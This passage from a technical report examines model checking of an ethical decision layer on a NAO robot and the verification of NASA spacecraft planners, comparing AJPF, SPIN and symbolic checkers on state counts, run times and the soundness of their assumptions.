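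Such circles could not violate the three law properties, since a robot that selects nothing cannot select the wrong task. Those properties were hard to check because of the size of the search. The constrained environment dealt with both the circles and the size of the search.

It did this by making two assumptions. One was that every individual comparison is transitive, so if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 beats task 3. Each distance has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible patterns across the three pairs. The table sorts these patterns by whether they are transitive and whether real distances could produce them under the robot's thresholds.

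| Pattern on one distance | Number | Transitive? | Possible under the thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks tie | 1 | yes | yes |
| Two tasks tie, and both beat the other | 3 | yes | yes |
| The tasks form a full order | 6 | yes | yes |
| One task beats two others that tie | 3 | yes | no |
| One task beats another, and the remaining task ties with both | 6 | yes | no |
| Task 1 beats 2, and 2 beats 3, but 1 and 3 tie (or the same with the tasks in another order) | 6 | no | no |
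| The tasks form a circle | 2 | no | no |

Transitivity leaves 19 of the 27 patterns. Walking distance and waiting time have no ties, so each has eight patterns, and removing the two circles leaves six. The total falls from 1,259,712 to

19 × 19 × 19 × 6 × 6 = 246,924,

which is about a fifth as many.

The other assumption was that the overall ranking is also transitive. Transitive individual comparisons do not guarantee this, because ties can still produce a cycle. Suppose that task 1 is safer for the human than task 2, and task 3 ties with both. On distance to the ordered destination, task 2 is best, task 3 is second and task 1 is worst. Each comparison is transitive, but overall task 1 beats task 2 on human safety, while task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1 on distance. Excluding such cases leaves 228,786 inputs, or 457,572 once the danger flag is included.

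The unconstrained environment has about 5.5 times as many inputs as the constrained one. If each input had taken as long as it did in the constrained check, checking one property would have taken between 15 and 18 days. The team's one-week attempt would therefore probably have failed even on a computer with plenty of memory.

### How safe the assumptions are

In a supplement to the paper, Bremner and colleagues defend both assumptions with informal proofs. Each comparison is transitive because distances and times are numbers, and "greater than" is transitive for numbers. The overall ranking also requires that any task that beats one of two tied tasks beat the other. The thresholds guarantee this because two tasks tie on a distance only when both are good enough, and no task can beat one that is good enough. The thresholds also rule out the circle above, where task 3 tied with task 2 on human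 safety although task 2 had lost to task 1. Since task 2 lost, it is not good enough and cannot tie with any task.

This argument seems right, but it also assumes that no two tasks ever have exactly the same value on any measure. Bremner and colleagues leave removing this assumption to future work. If the two best tasks tied on everything, including the tie-breaker, neither would beat the other and the robot would select nothing. Two measured distances are unlikely to match exactly, but two waiting times could match more easily, for example if both were zero.

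The constrained environment was also looser than necessary, allowing 19 patterns for each distance when the thresholds permit only the ten in the table. Ten patterns per distance would give 10 × 10 × 10 × 6 × 6 = 36,000 inputs before counting the danger flag, less than a sixth of the number the team's assumptions allowed. If each input took the same time to check, each property would take 10 to 12 hours instead of about three days.

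With the tighter environment, the proof would depend on the threshold code being correct. AJPF never ran that code but received the comparison results from the environment, so errors in how the robot measures or compares distances were outside the check with either environment. But an error that produced one of the nine excluded patterns would put the robot in a situation that the tighter proof had not covered. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to monitor for broken assumptions while a system runs.

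### Why the checker slowed down

Going from two tasks to three increased the number of states about 1,430-fold and the checking time about 5,300-fold or slightly more, depending on the property. For the first-law property, AJPF processed about 28 states a second with two tasks and only about 7 with three. At the two-task speed, the three-task check would have taken about 17 hours instead of 64.

The most likely cause is that each decision takes more work, since three tasks need 15 comparisons and two tasks need only five. If the work per state grew in proportion, this alone would explain a threefold slowdown, which is most of the difference.

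Memory could account for some of the rest. AJPF has to recognise states it has already visited, and 8 GB shared among 1.7 million states leaves less than 5 kilobytes for each. A computer short of memory spends more time clearing space. The constrained environment may also have slowed the search if it generated impossible combinations and then discarded them. Bremner and colleagues give only total times, so we can only guess how much each cause contributed. Start-up time would have made the two-task check look slower than it was, so the true slowdown may be slightly greater than the measured one.

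Even 28 states a second is slow, probably in part because the agent runs on Java PathFinder's own virtual machine. The MCAPL Project, which publishes AJPF, has moved some of the processing out of that virtual machine to make checks more efficient.

Bremner and colleagues admit that their approach had the drawbacks of program model checking without its main advantage, because AJPF checked only a Java model of the NAO's rules.

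### A fourth task and a fifth

The team reported no check with four tasks, and the counts below show why the same method would be hopeless. They leave out the danger flag, which would double every entry. The column for transitive comparisons also leaves out the rule about the overall ranking.

| Tasks | Pairs | All combinations | Transitive comparisons only | Possible under the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
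| 2 | 1 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,259,712 | 246,924 | 36,000 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.6 trillion | 6 billion | 40 million |
| 5 | 10 | 2 × 10^20 | 1 × 10^15 | 126 billion |

With four tasks, each distance has 219 transitive patterns, and walking distance and waiting time have 24 possible orders each. This gives 219 × 219 × 219 × 24 × 24, or about 6 billion inputs, about 24,500 times as many as with three tasks. If checking one property takes three days with three tasks, it would take about 200 years with four. This assumes the checker spends the same time on each input, but the slowdown from two tasks to three suggests each input would take longer.

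On the same assumption, the tighter environment would cut the time for checking four tasks to about a year and a half per property. That is still impractical, but a faster program or a large group of computers could make it feasible. Five tasks would take more than 4,000 years in the tighter environment and about 36 million years with transitivity alone.

### Five trials with real robots

The team also tried the layer on a real NAO. A second NAO played the human, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two objects on the far side. Object A counted as dangerous and object B as safe. Four cameras tracked both robots, and the ethical layer made a decision about once a second.

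The robot's ordinary controller always proposed two tasks, going to A and going to B. If both left the human too close to danger, the planner added three points on the human's predicted path where the robot could block the human's way. These were the earliest point the robot could reach in time and two points further along.

| Trial | The "human" | The robot's own goal or order | Tasks compared | What the robot did |
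|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stands still | own goal: A | 2 | went to B |
| Obedience | stands still | order: A | 2 | went to A |
| Save human | walks towards A | own goal: B | 5 | blocked the human, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | walks towards A | order: A | 5 | blocked the human, then went to A |
| Save human, with tie-breaker | walks towards A | own goal: B | 5 | blocked the human nearer to A, then went to B |

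In the first "save human" trial, the human would have got too close to danger if the robot had gone to A, gone to B or waited at the last of the three points. Waiting at either of the other two points would have kept the human safe. The robot chose the earlier of these two because it was further from the dangerous object, although still closer to it than the robot's own safety threshold allowed.

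The trial with the tie-breaker used shorter safety distances, so both points were safe for the robot and the human. The robot chose the later point because it could wait there longer, which made the interception more accurate. It met the human on the path, whereas in the trials without the tie-breaker it had misjudged its travel time and approached the human from the side.

The trials tested several things that AJPF did not, and the threshold code is the best example. The paper's printed definition of the distance comparisons appears to be backwards, so a robot that followed it literally would choose to leave the human closer to danger. A robot with that mistake in its code could still pass the AJPF check, because the environment supplied the comparison results directly, but the mistake would show at once in the laboratory. The NAO moved to protect the human, so its code evidently had the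 comparison the right way round.

The trials are weak evidence of how often a rescue succeeds. Bremner and colleagues describe one run for each setting, which they call representative of several, and give no success rate. The human always walked at about 2 centimetres a second and the robot at about 4. The earlier e-puck experiments, whose results include how often the robot saved one or both humans, provide more evidence about what happens when time is short.

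The trials and the proof also covered slightly different rules. AJPF checked the version of the layer for a robot that has received an order, with the tie-breaker switched on. The two trials that included an order had the tie-breaker switched off, and the trial with the tie-breaker apparently had no order. Going by the paper's descriptions, no trial used exactly the rules that AJPF checked. All the versions share most of their comparisons, so the difference is small, but the trials do not directly confirm the checked version.

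Neither method tests whether Asimov's laws are good laws, as Dennis and Fisher acknowledge for the proof.

### Whether three tasks were enough

Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three tasks is sufficient for this layer, because their planner adds exactly three when the controller's own tasks would leave the human too close to danger.

The trials contradict this. The layer adds the planner's three tasks to the controller's two and compares all five, so the robot compared either two tasks or five, never three. The two-task check has the right number of tasks for the first two trials, but neither check has the right number for the three trials in which the robot saved someone.

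Suppose a faulty layer looked only at the first three tasks on its list: going to A, going to B and the earliest interception point. It would behave correctly with two or three tasks, so it would pass every check the team ran. It would also choose correctly in the first "save human" trial, because the earliest point was the best one. But it would choose wrongly in the trial with the tie-breaker, because the best task, the second interception point, was fourth on the list. The human would still be safe, and an observer might not notice the error without reading the robot's log.

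This fault seems unlikely in such a short program. The layer compares tasks two at a time and treats them all alike, which suggests that a small check might replace a larger one. But showing this would need a separate argument, and Bremner and colleagues rely only on the number of tasks the planner adds.

Changing the robot could make their claim true in most cases. The planner runs only when both of the controller's tasks leave the human too close to danger. If at least one of the planner's tasks keeps the human safe, neither of the controller's tasks can be chosen, because the ranking puts human safety first. The layer could discard them and compare only the planner's three tasks without changing the robot's choice. This assumes that the planner's trigger and the ranking use the same threshold for danger. If none of the planner's tasks kept the human safe, the layer would have to keep all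 five, because one of the controller's tasks might be the least bad. The three-task proof would still not cover that case, where a wrong choice could do the most harm.

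## The same checks with fewer cases or a faster tool

The NAO's three-task check took days because AJPF had to search 1.7 million states at only about seven a second. A checker a thousand times as fast would have finished each property in four or five minutes. In the same constrained environment, it would still need about ten weeks for four tasks and some 36,000 years for five, because there would be so many more combinations to check.

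### Why AJPF is slow

In AJPF, an interpreter written in Java carries out the agent's rules. The interpreter runs on Java PathFinder's modified virtual machine, which is itself a Java program running on an ordinary Java virtual machine. A single step by the agent can therefore require a great many steps in the layers below.

In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check an agent whose only goal was to pick up an object. AJPF visited 11 states but executed about 1.05 million Java instructions in 4 seconds, or almost 100,000 per state, including start-up.

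Plain Java PathFinder took 7 minutes and 3 seconds to check the same property on the same machine, and visited 11,080 states. It branched wherever the agent and its environment could take turns, whereas AJPF treats a whole reasoning cycle as one indivisible step. Bordini and colleagues put the speed-up at more than 150-fold, although their times give about 106-fold. Almost all of the speed-up came from visiting fewer states, since AJPF executed fewer instructions per second than plain Java PathFinder. However, AJPF misses any belief that appears and disappears within one cycle.

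Dennis and colleagues timed AJPF on satellite agents that make no ethical decisions. The rows below involve different properties, all checked on a 2.8 GHz MacBook.

| Agent | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, nothing breaks | 33 | 10 s | 3.3 |
| One satellite, one thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s | 6.6 |
| One satellite, three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s | 3.5 |
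| Leader of four satellites, one formation | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s | 1.3 |
| Leader of four satellites, formation changes | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s | 0.9 |

Seven states a second is quite fast by this standard, so ethical reasoning does not seem unusually slow to run. The NAO's check took days because it covered about 100 times as many states as the largest satellite check. Dennis and colleagues attribute the differences in speed to the work needed to generate each state, which increases when an agent does a lot of logical deduction.

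### Building the model once

For each property, AJPF runs the program to build a graph of the reachable states and searches that graph for a violation. Dennis, Fisher and Webster split these jobs between two tools in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*. AJPF built the graph and wrote it to a file, and another checker searched it. Each state in the file is only a number and a list of which relevant statements are true, so the second checker doesn't have to run any Java.

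They tried this with SPIN, a widely used checker that engineers have also applied to spacecraft planners. The program was again a leader agent for four satellites, and each property was longer than the last. The table shows four of the six results, and the paper gives no state counts for this test.

| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF builds the graph | SPIN checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
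| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 6 | failed (stack overflow) | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

Building the graph took at least 98% of the time, so a faster second stage made almost no difference to the time needed to check a single property. An earlier version of this work, Dennis, Fisher and Webster's *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, argued that exporting the graph makes checking more efficient. In the later version, the expected gain is limited to cases where a team checks several properties on one graph.

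That gain can be large. The sixth property contains every statement used in the other five, so a graph built for it would work for all six. Building it took 22 minutes, and SPIN's checks took about a minute in total. AJPF alone took 80 minutes to check the first five.

For the NAO, building the graph once would replace four searches of about three days each. The new total might be three to six days, because AJPF builds the graph more slowly when it has to track more statements. In the satellite test, building took twice as long for the longest property as for the shortest.

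Exporting also has drawbacks. When AJPF checks an "eventually" property by itself, it can stop following a run as soon as the required event happens, but an exported graph has to be complete. A regulator would also have to assess two tools instead of one.

The tests with PRISM do include state counts. The programs were agents for unmanned aircraft.

| States | AJPF builds the graph | PRISM checks it |
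|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 s | 1.3 s |
| 42 | 3 s | 1.3 s |
| 98 | 6 s | 1.3 s |
| 200 | 10 s | 1.3 s |
| 408 | 19 s | 1.3 s |

AJPF's time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. PRISM's time stayed the same because, according to Dennis and colleagues, nearly all of it was start-up time. Building the graph was again the slow part in all but the smallest model.

### Searching whole sets of states

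AJPF and SPIN examine states one at a time. A symbolic model checker works with sets of states, each set described by a formula. In the hole robot's four-action engine, for example, the formula "a1 makes the human fall" describes 32,768 of the 65,536 inputs. The checker begins with a formula for the starting states, calculates one formula describing all the states one step away, adds those states to the set, and repeats until it finds no new states.

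Many symbolic checkers store these formulas as binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a flow chart of yes/no questions in a fixed order, with identical parts included only once. Its size can depend heavily on that order. Suppose a diagram is used to check whether two plans with ten labels each have identical labels. If the questions cover label 1 on both plans, then label 2 on both, and so on, the diagram only has to record whether the plans have matched so far, and 30 questions are enough. If all of plan A's labels come first, it has to record every possible pattern of those labels, and the diagram needs 3,069 questions.

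Symbolic checking therefore helps most when the sets have a regular structure and the tool finds a good order. *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (2016) cites a well-known 1992 paper with "10^20 states and beyond" in its title. But some formulas produce enormous diagrams whatever the order.

Exporting a graph from AJPF to PRISM, a symbolic checker, does not provide this benefit, because AJPF has already visited every state individually by the time PRISM receives the graph. Avoiding that would require writing the ethical rule itself in a symbolic checker's language. The proof would then apply to that model and not to the code that runs on the robot.

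### Ethical models checked in seconds

Abeywickrama and colleagues, in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023), wrote such a model. They used MCMAS, a symbolic checker for systems of several agents, to check a model of two teams of drones and human commanders responding to a disaster. The model has 11 agents, 31 formulas to check and about 7 × 10^38 reachable states. The run took 9.5 seconds.

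This is over 10^32 times as many states as in the NAO's check, but the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a symbolic check is. For example, a system with 129 independent yes/no variables has about 6.8 × 10^38 states, and if it can reach all of them, the formula for the whole set is "true".

The drones' ethical choices also vary much less than the NAO's. A drone that has lost contact can keep waiting, crash into an empty field, or hit infrastructure, another aircraft, animals or people. The engineers gave each consequence a fixed score in advance, and each action has exactly one consequence. In the utilitarian version, the model permits the actions with the best score. Several formulas check that after the drone evaluates a set of consequences, it moves to the matching set of permitted actions. No planner supplies new options with unexpected labels. Abeywickrama and colleagues say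 that the state count demonstrates scalability, but a model of one size cannot show how checking time would grow with more options.

Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, did vary the size of their model. They used the symbolic checker NuSMV on an unmanned aircraft that has to get past obstacles before take-off, a case adapted from the work on Ethan. They asked six questions about models with 3 to 40 obstacles, and every answer took between 41 and 116 milliseconds. The time to check whether the aircraft can eventually take off rose only from 60 to 74 milliseconds.

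The growth is probably slow because they modelled each new obstacle as one more section in the existing sequence of movements. If each of 40 obstacles could instead be present or absent, there would be about a trillion arrangements. The aircraft's properties are also easier to satisfy than the NAO's. Four of the six require only that the aircraft can reach some situation, such as take-off, on at least one path, whereas the NAO's have to hold for every choice the robot could make.

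These times therefore don't show which tool is faster. The models differ in what varies and in what the researchers checked, and AJPF ran a program while the other two checkers searched hand-written models. A fair comparison would require giving both kinds of checker the same rule and the same inputs.

The NAO's rule would be a good candidate for a symbolic checker. Its comparisons fit into 25 yes/no variables for three tasks and 81 for five, well below the drone model's equivalent of 129. The checker might handle five tasks in seconds, though only a trial would confirm it. Switching to it would lose fairly little realism, because AJPF already checked only a Java translation of the NAO's Python rules.

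### Interchangeable plans and unused labels

A team can also keep its checker and remove redundant inputs. If a program treats all plans alike, it should make the same choice whatever order the planner lists them in. The checker then needs to test only one ordering of each set of plans. This is called symmetry reduction.

Each action in the four-action engine has one of 16 patterns of outcomes. If order does not matter, the number of ways to assign p patterns to n actions is

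(n + p − 1)! / (n! × (p − 1)!)

With 16 patterns and four actions, this reduces the number of inputs from 65,536 to 3,876. The times below are estimates based on the average time per input in the original two-hour check.

| Actions | Inputs in every order | Inputs ignoring order | Time per property, ignoring order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,876 | about 7 minutes |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 15,504 | about 28 minutes |
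| 6 | 16,777,216 | 54,264 | about 1 hour 40 minutes |

Without symmetry, six actions would take about three weeks. The team would have to rewrite its property to cover whichever action the engine selects, instead of only a1. One search would then cover all the actions. Even with symmetry, the number of patterns doubles with every extra label.

Dennis and colleagues also recommend storing every set in one standard form. If an agent stores the same two beliefs in a different order on different runs, Java PathFinder treats the results as different states.

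Abstraction merges inputs that differ only in ways that do not matter. In the satellite study, Dennis and colleagues replaced every possible plan name with "plan", because the agent passed the name on without reading it. Ethan only counts how many concerns a plan violates at each rank, so the four possible combinations of violations for two concerns of the same rank can be reduced to the counts 0, 1 and 2.

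Merging inputs is safe only if both the engine and the property being checked ignore the difference between them. If the hole robot's programmer gave falls and collisions the same severity, the engine would treat them alike, but checking a property about falling into the hole would still require separate labels.

Both reductions would help with the NAO. The NAO's final tie-breaker uses walking distance, waiting time and the danger flag, and none of the three law properties mentions these inputs. If the program uses the danger flag for nothing else, the environment can replace all three inputs with a single tie-breaking order. By symmetry, the team can then number the tasks in that order, so only the three distances still vary.

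| Tasks | Possible under the thresholds, with the danger flag | With a single tie-breaking order | With symmetry as well | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | about 10 minutes |
| 4 | 79 million | 1.7 million | 68,921 | about 11 hours |
| 5 | 252 billion | 1 billion | 8.7 million | about 2 months |

These times assume that each input takes as long on average as in the original three-task check, so they are probably too low for four and five tasks. The reduced check would also skip the code that chooses between walking distance and waiting time, although a programmer could test that code separately with two cases. Checking five tasks, the number the robot compared in its rescues, would still take too long.

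### When two tasks are enough

For the NAO's rule, a short proof could replace the larger checks. The argument below is original to this report, not a published result, and is based on Bremner and colleagues' description of the rule.

The robot selects a task only if that task beats every rival in a separate comparison. If it broke one of the law properties by selecting task 1 over task 2 when five tasks were available, it would break the same property with only those two available, because task 1 would still win their comparison. But AJPF tried every possible result for two tasks and found no violation, so the robot cannot break that property with five tasks or any other number.

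The two-task check took less than a minute per property. This part of the argument holds even if the comparisons are not transitive, and it also covers the rescues with five tasks, which the three-day check did not.

The same argument could apply to other systems. Dennis and Fisher describe Ethan's property as comparing the chosen plan with all the available alternatives. The hole robot's filter also gives the same winner between two actions whether or not other actions are present. With two actions there are only 256 inputs, and checking them would take about half a minute at the engine's average speed.

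Showing that the robot eventually selects a task requires a different proof, because a task that beats one rival may lose to another. The proof requires that every pair of tasks has exactly one winner and that no three tasks beat one another in a circle.

1. Take the task that wins the most comparisons, and call it T.
2. Suppose that another task, U, beats T.
3. U must also beat every task that T beats. If T beat some task V and V beat U, then T, V and U would form a circle.
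4. U therefore has all of T's wins plus its win over T, so it has more wins than T. This contradicts the choice of T.

No task beats T, so T beats all the others and the robot can select it. This works for any number of tasks.

The informal proofs by Bremner and colleagues rule out circles and pairs with two winners, but not pairs that tie on everything. Such a tie is more likely with more tasks, since five tasks form ten pairs. The programmer could break any remaining tie in favor of the task listed earlier. The order of the list would then matter only in ties that the laws don't break.

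The law argument works only if other tasks cannot affect the comparison between tasks 1 and 2. Suppose a different ethical layer rejects every plan with above-average risk and then picks the fastest plan left. Plan A is slow and has a risk of 1, and plan B is fast and has a risk of 3. The average is 2, so the layer rejects B and picks A. If the planner adds plan C, with a risk of 8, the average rises to 4 and the layer picks B. This layer never chooses the riskier of two plans, so it would pass a two-plan check but fail a three-plan check.

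The program must also follow the rule for every task on its list. The hypothetical layer that looked only at its first three tasks would pass the two-task check too. To rule out this fault, a programmer would have to inspect the loop over the tasks or prove that it reaches all of them. The reduced four-task check in the table above, which takes about 11 hours per property, would catch this fault but not one that appears only with a fifth task. The small-case argument replaces computing time with human reasoning about the code, and people make mistakes in proofs and code reviews.

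### Beliefs kept from earlier decisions

The NAO chooses again about once a second, so information from one decision could affect the next. Whether this invalidates the argument depends on what the agent stores between decisions.

Some memories do not invalidate a check with fewer cases. Ethan's record of the plans it has already tried removes plans from the list, but it does not change which of the remaining plans is better. A remembered danger flag would not matter for the NAO either, because the two-task check already covers both values of the flag.

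A memory that changes the comparison itself is a more serious problem. Suppose a programmer made the robot favour its current task, to stop it from switching back and forth. With three tasks, the robot might compare tasks 1 and 2 while carrying out task 3. A two-task check might never reach this situation, because after the first decision the current task is always one of the two being compared. To cover it, the two-task environment would have to let the robot start with some other task in progress.

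Outdated comparisons could leave the agent with contradictory beliefs even with two tasks. If the human moved and the agent kept its old belief that task 1 is safer, it might also believe that task 2 is safer. AJPF could find this fault with two tasks, but only if its runs included at least two decisions with different inputs.

The recorded state counts suggest that the checked model did not accumulate comparisons in this way. If the agent had kept every comparison over just two decisions, the two-task check would have had at least 216 × 216 = 46,656 states instead of 1,192. Either the agent cleared its old comparisons, or each run contained only one decision, in which case the check would give no information about outdated beliefs on the working robot. The files that Bremner and colleagues archived should show which happened. If the agent does not already clear its comparisons before each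 new decision, adding that step would remove the problem.

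## Spacecraft planners, searched in full or tested by sample

The checks of Ethan, the hole robot and the NAO tested the choice among plans, not the plans themselves. NASA engineers had to test the plans, because the planners on two of their spacecraft sent commands without a person approving each one. They mostly tested the planners on samples of inputs. Some engineers also used SPIN to search for bad plans that the planner's rules would allow.

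### What a planning model permits

A planner of this kind is a general search program. Engineers describe the spacecraft in a planning model, which lists possible activities, the resources each one uses, the conditions it needs and any constraints on order. Most errors are in these models rather than in the search program, according to the organisers' preface to Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*.

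Havelund, Groce and colleagues use a planetary rover as a small example in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*. The rover starts with 75 units of power, can hold 100 and must never drop below 10.

| Activity | Power | Data buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | uses 70 | must be empty before, full afterwards |
| Uplink (send the results) | uses 30 | no condition on its contents |
| Charge | adds 25 | not used |

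The rover's goal is to complete an experiment. It can do this either by charging alone or by carrying out all three activities, provided that charging finishes before drilling ends. The model permits every plan that meets these conditions.

ASPEN, a planner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, looks for one good plan quickly. It uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which possibilities to try, and it ignores most of the others. A hundred good plans from ASPEN therefore do not show that the model rules out bad ones. If ASPEN returns no plan, there may be none, or the search may have missed it.

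### Sampling billions of inputs

The first of the two spacecraft was Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA used to try out new technology. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tested its planner. They chose a few values for each of 20 inputs, such as the start time and the state of the camera. Those values give about 31 billion combinations, including impossible ones. The team ran 289 cases. Each round took about six working weeks, mostly because people had to update the tests and work out why cases had failed.

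One set of 119 test cases changed a single input at a time from a plan known to work, and found 104 bugs. A second set of 126 covered every possible pair of values and found 25 more. Testers found another 64 through interface tests and by chance. The pair tests had missed one of the bugs found by chance, which depended on three values together: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next navigation pictures were due, and how long the spacecraft needed to turn towards an asteroid.

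The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith, Feather and Muscettola say they had no objective measure of its reliability. They had concentrated on the missions they expected, and late in the project a two-day mission replaced the six-day one. They write in one place that the change exposed no new bugs, and in another that it made the planner fail to find plans in new cases.

The other spacecraft was Earth Observer 1 (EO-1), a satellite that photographed events such as floods and eruptions and planned its own follow-up pictures. It used a version of ASPEN called CASPER. Cichy, Chien and colleagues calculated in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (2004) that testing just a normal and a failed value of every parameter would take 2^36 cases, or about 69 billion. Each case took a few hours, and at three hours each, one computer would need over 20 million years.

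The team instead started from a typical mission, varied its values at random, mostly within the expected range, and added unexpected events. In the first six months, the tests covered more than six years of simulated operations, or a little over 300 cases of seven simulated days each. Before a version could fly, it had to complete a simulated year on ordinary computers without an identified failure, then a month on a closer match to the flight hardware and a week on the flight testbeds.

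A separate monitor checked the commands for safety violations. Its programmers wrote it without using the planning model. This was a sensible precaution because the team had generated some of the checks in the next layer of software from that model, so a mistake in the model could appear in both layers. In one excerpt that Cichy and colleagues print, an instrument's cover must be open according to the comment, but the planning constraint and the generated check both require "closed". This may just be a misprint or an odd naming convention.

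### Asking SPIN for a bad plan

In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (2005), Smith, Holzmann and colleagues wrote the planning model in SPIN's language, Promela, and stated formally what a good plan must do. SPIN then searched for any permitted sequence that broke this requirement.

In one example, the planner had to schedule five activities that produce data. The buffer could hold four blocks, and only two activities were available to clear space. SPIN found a sequence that used both at the start, when the buffer was empty. Four data-producing activities then filled it, and the fifth never ran.

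Havelund and colleagues, including two people from the earlier work, later automated the translation with a tool called MAP. MAP turns each activity into a small process with a start and a finish. An activity can start only when its required resources are available and its conditions are met. SPIN then tries the possible orders of starts and finishes.

The tester finds plans with a certain feature by having SPIN try to prove that no such plan exists. Any counterexample is a plan with that feature. The team searched the rover model three times.

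1. They asked for a sequence that includes an uplink. SPIN returned one in which the rover sent its results before drilling. The uplink activity had no rule that the buffer must be full, so the team added one.
2. They repeated the search, and SPIN found nothing. Drilling and sending use 100 units, exactly what the rover has after charging, but it must keep 10 in reserve. The team raised the starting power to 85 and the capacity to 110, and SPIN found a plan to drill, charge and send.
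3. They asked for a sequence with an uplink but no earlier drilling. SPIN found none.

The second result shows an advantage of SPIN over ASPEN. SPIN's search established that no sequence could work, whereas if ASPEN had failed to find one, a working sequence might still have existed.

The EO-1 model was much larger, with over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines, which MAP turned into about 4,000 lines of Promela. Its designers worried that one activity might read from the satellite's data recorder while another wrote to it. Two SPIN searches found no such overlap.

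| States explored | One processor | Eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

On one processor SPIN covered more than 10,000 states a second, compared with about seven for AJPF on the NAO.

Neither search was complete. If each state took 100 bytes, storing 2.5 billion of them would need 250 GB of memory. SPIN instead used bit-state hashing, which marks each visited state by setting a few bits in a large table. If two different states have the same bits, SPIN wrongly treats the second as already visited and may miss states that it could reach only from there. Any violation it finds is real within the model, but finding none does not prove that the model has none.

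Havelund and colleagues say that the method can verify the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", but they give neither that probability nor the total number of states, so the 2.5 billion could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. The EO-1 search was a very large sample, and only the small rover model seems to have been searched in full.

### What each method could miss

The difference between testing and SPIN's analysis is less clear than Havelund and colleagues suggest. They contrast about 100 plans that testers inspect by hand with billions that SPIN analyses. But SPIN's recorded figures count states, and a plan is a sequence of states, so the figures don't give the number of plans it covered. EO-1's testers had also automated their checks and run about 300 week-long cases.

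Those tests covered things that SPIN could not check. MAP leaves out times and durations, numbers with fractions, priorities, and one way for an activity to change a value belonging to another. The user must also rewrite any C++ functions that the model calls. One of EO-1's cameras must not stay on for more than 19 minutes, because it could overheat. The tests could detect a breach of this limit, but SPIN could not, because the translated model records only the order of events. The three-value bug on Deep Space 1 also depended on lengths of time, so SPIN would probably have missed it in a MAP translation, however many states it searched. Havelund and two other researchers had already applied UPPAAL, a model checker that does represent time, to planning models.

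SPIN is good at finding unusual orders of events. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied it to the software that carried out plans on Deep Space 1 and found five errors in how concurrent processes interacted. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors, but translating the software for SPIN by hand took a lot of work.

Running the planner also shows whether it can find a plan in time, which a search of its model cannot show. From one late set of 88 cases, the Deep Space 1 team estimated that the planner would fail at 0.5% of possible start times.

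### Bad sequences that no planner would produce

A search that ignores the planner's goal can raise false alarms. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, cite the buffer example above. The planner's goal was to schedule five data-producing activities, so a sound planner would reject a sequence with only four. Engineers who tried to eliminate that sequence might add needless restrictions and block useful plans.

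This criticism seems right if all five activities are compulsory, but the sequence is a real risk if the planner can drop a goal when it runs short of time or space.

Havelund and colleagues had warned that many permitted sequences achieve nothing meaningful, and that a requirement on every run should apply only to runs that do. But their first rover counterexample has the same problem. With the original power limits, the rover could not complete any experiment that included an uplink, so a planner with that goal would never have returned the sequence. The counterexample still exposed a real mistake, a missing rule about the buffer. If the team had corrected only the power limits, the rover could have sent an empty buffer, charged, drilled and finished with exactly 10 units left, without sending its results.

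Shrinah and Eder recommend including the goal in the check. Let p be the condition that must always hold and g the planner's goal. The checker has to prove

¬(◇¬p ∧ ◇g)

which means that no run both breaks the condition and reaches the goal. The model also blocks every further step once the goal holds, because a planner would stop there.

The worked example is a cave diver who uses one tank of oxygen for each swim between locations and one for taking a photograph. The diver can carry four tanks and can surface only at the entrance. The goal is to photograph the next location and get out of the water, on the condition that the diver never runs out of oxygen away from the entrance.

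| What the check includes | Sequence returned | Why the planner would not produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The condition only | Take one tank, swim in, run out | It achieves nothing |
| The photograph as the goal | Take two tanks, swim in, take the photograph, run out | The full goal includes getting out |
| The full goal, without the block | Take four tanks, complete the dive, go back in, run out | The goal was already complete |
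| The full goal, with the block | None | |

The last search was exhaustive, so no plan the model permits for this goal drowns the diver. But the second row shows that an operator who asked only for the photograph could get a fatal plan, because only the goal requires the diver to come back.

The block removes only the steps after the goal, so the checker could still return a run that makes an unnecessary detour, breaks the condition, recovers and then reaches the goal. This is a gap in the method, because Shrinah and Eder limit it to planners that never include unnecessary steps and say that it returns only sequences such a planner could produce. The gap does not affect the diver example, since the diver does not recover from drowning, but it could affect a condition such as "the battery stays above 10%".

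Adding the goal can make the search longer or shorter. Shrinah and Eder measured this on artificial models of about a million states, which they kept small enough for a full search to fit in 10 GB of memory. When the model contained an error that came before the goal, SPIN explored more states than in an ordinary check, because it had to continue from the error to the goal. When there was no error, it explored fewer, because it could ignore states beyond the goal. Each result covers one starting state and one goal, so a team has to repeat the check for every goal the planner might receive.

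### What this adds to a check of the ethical layer

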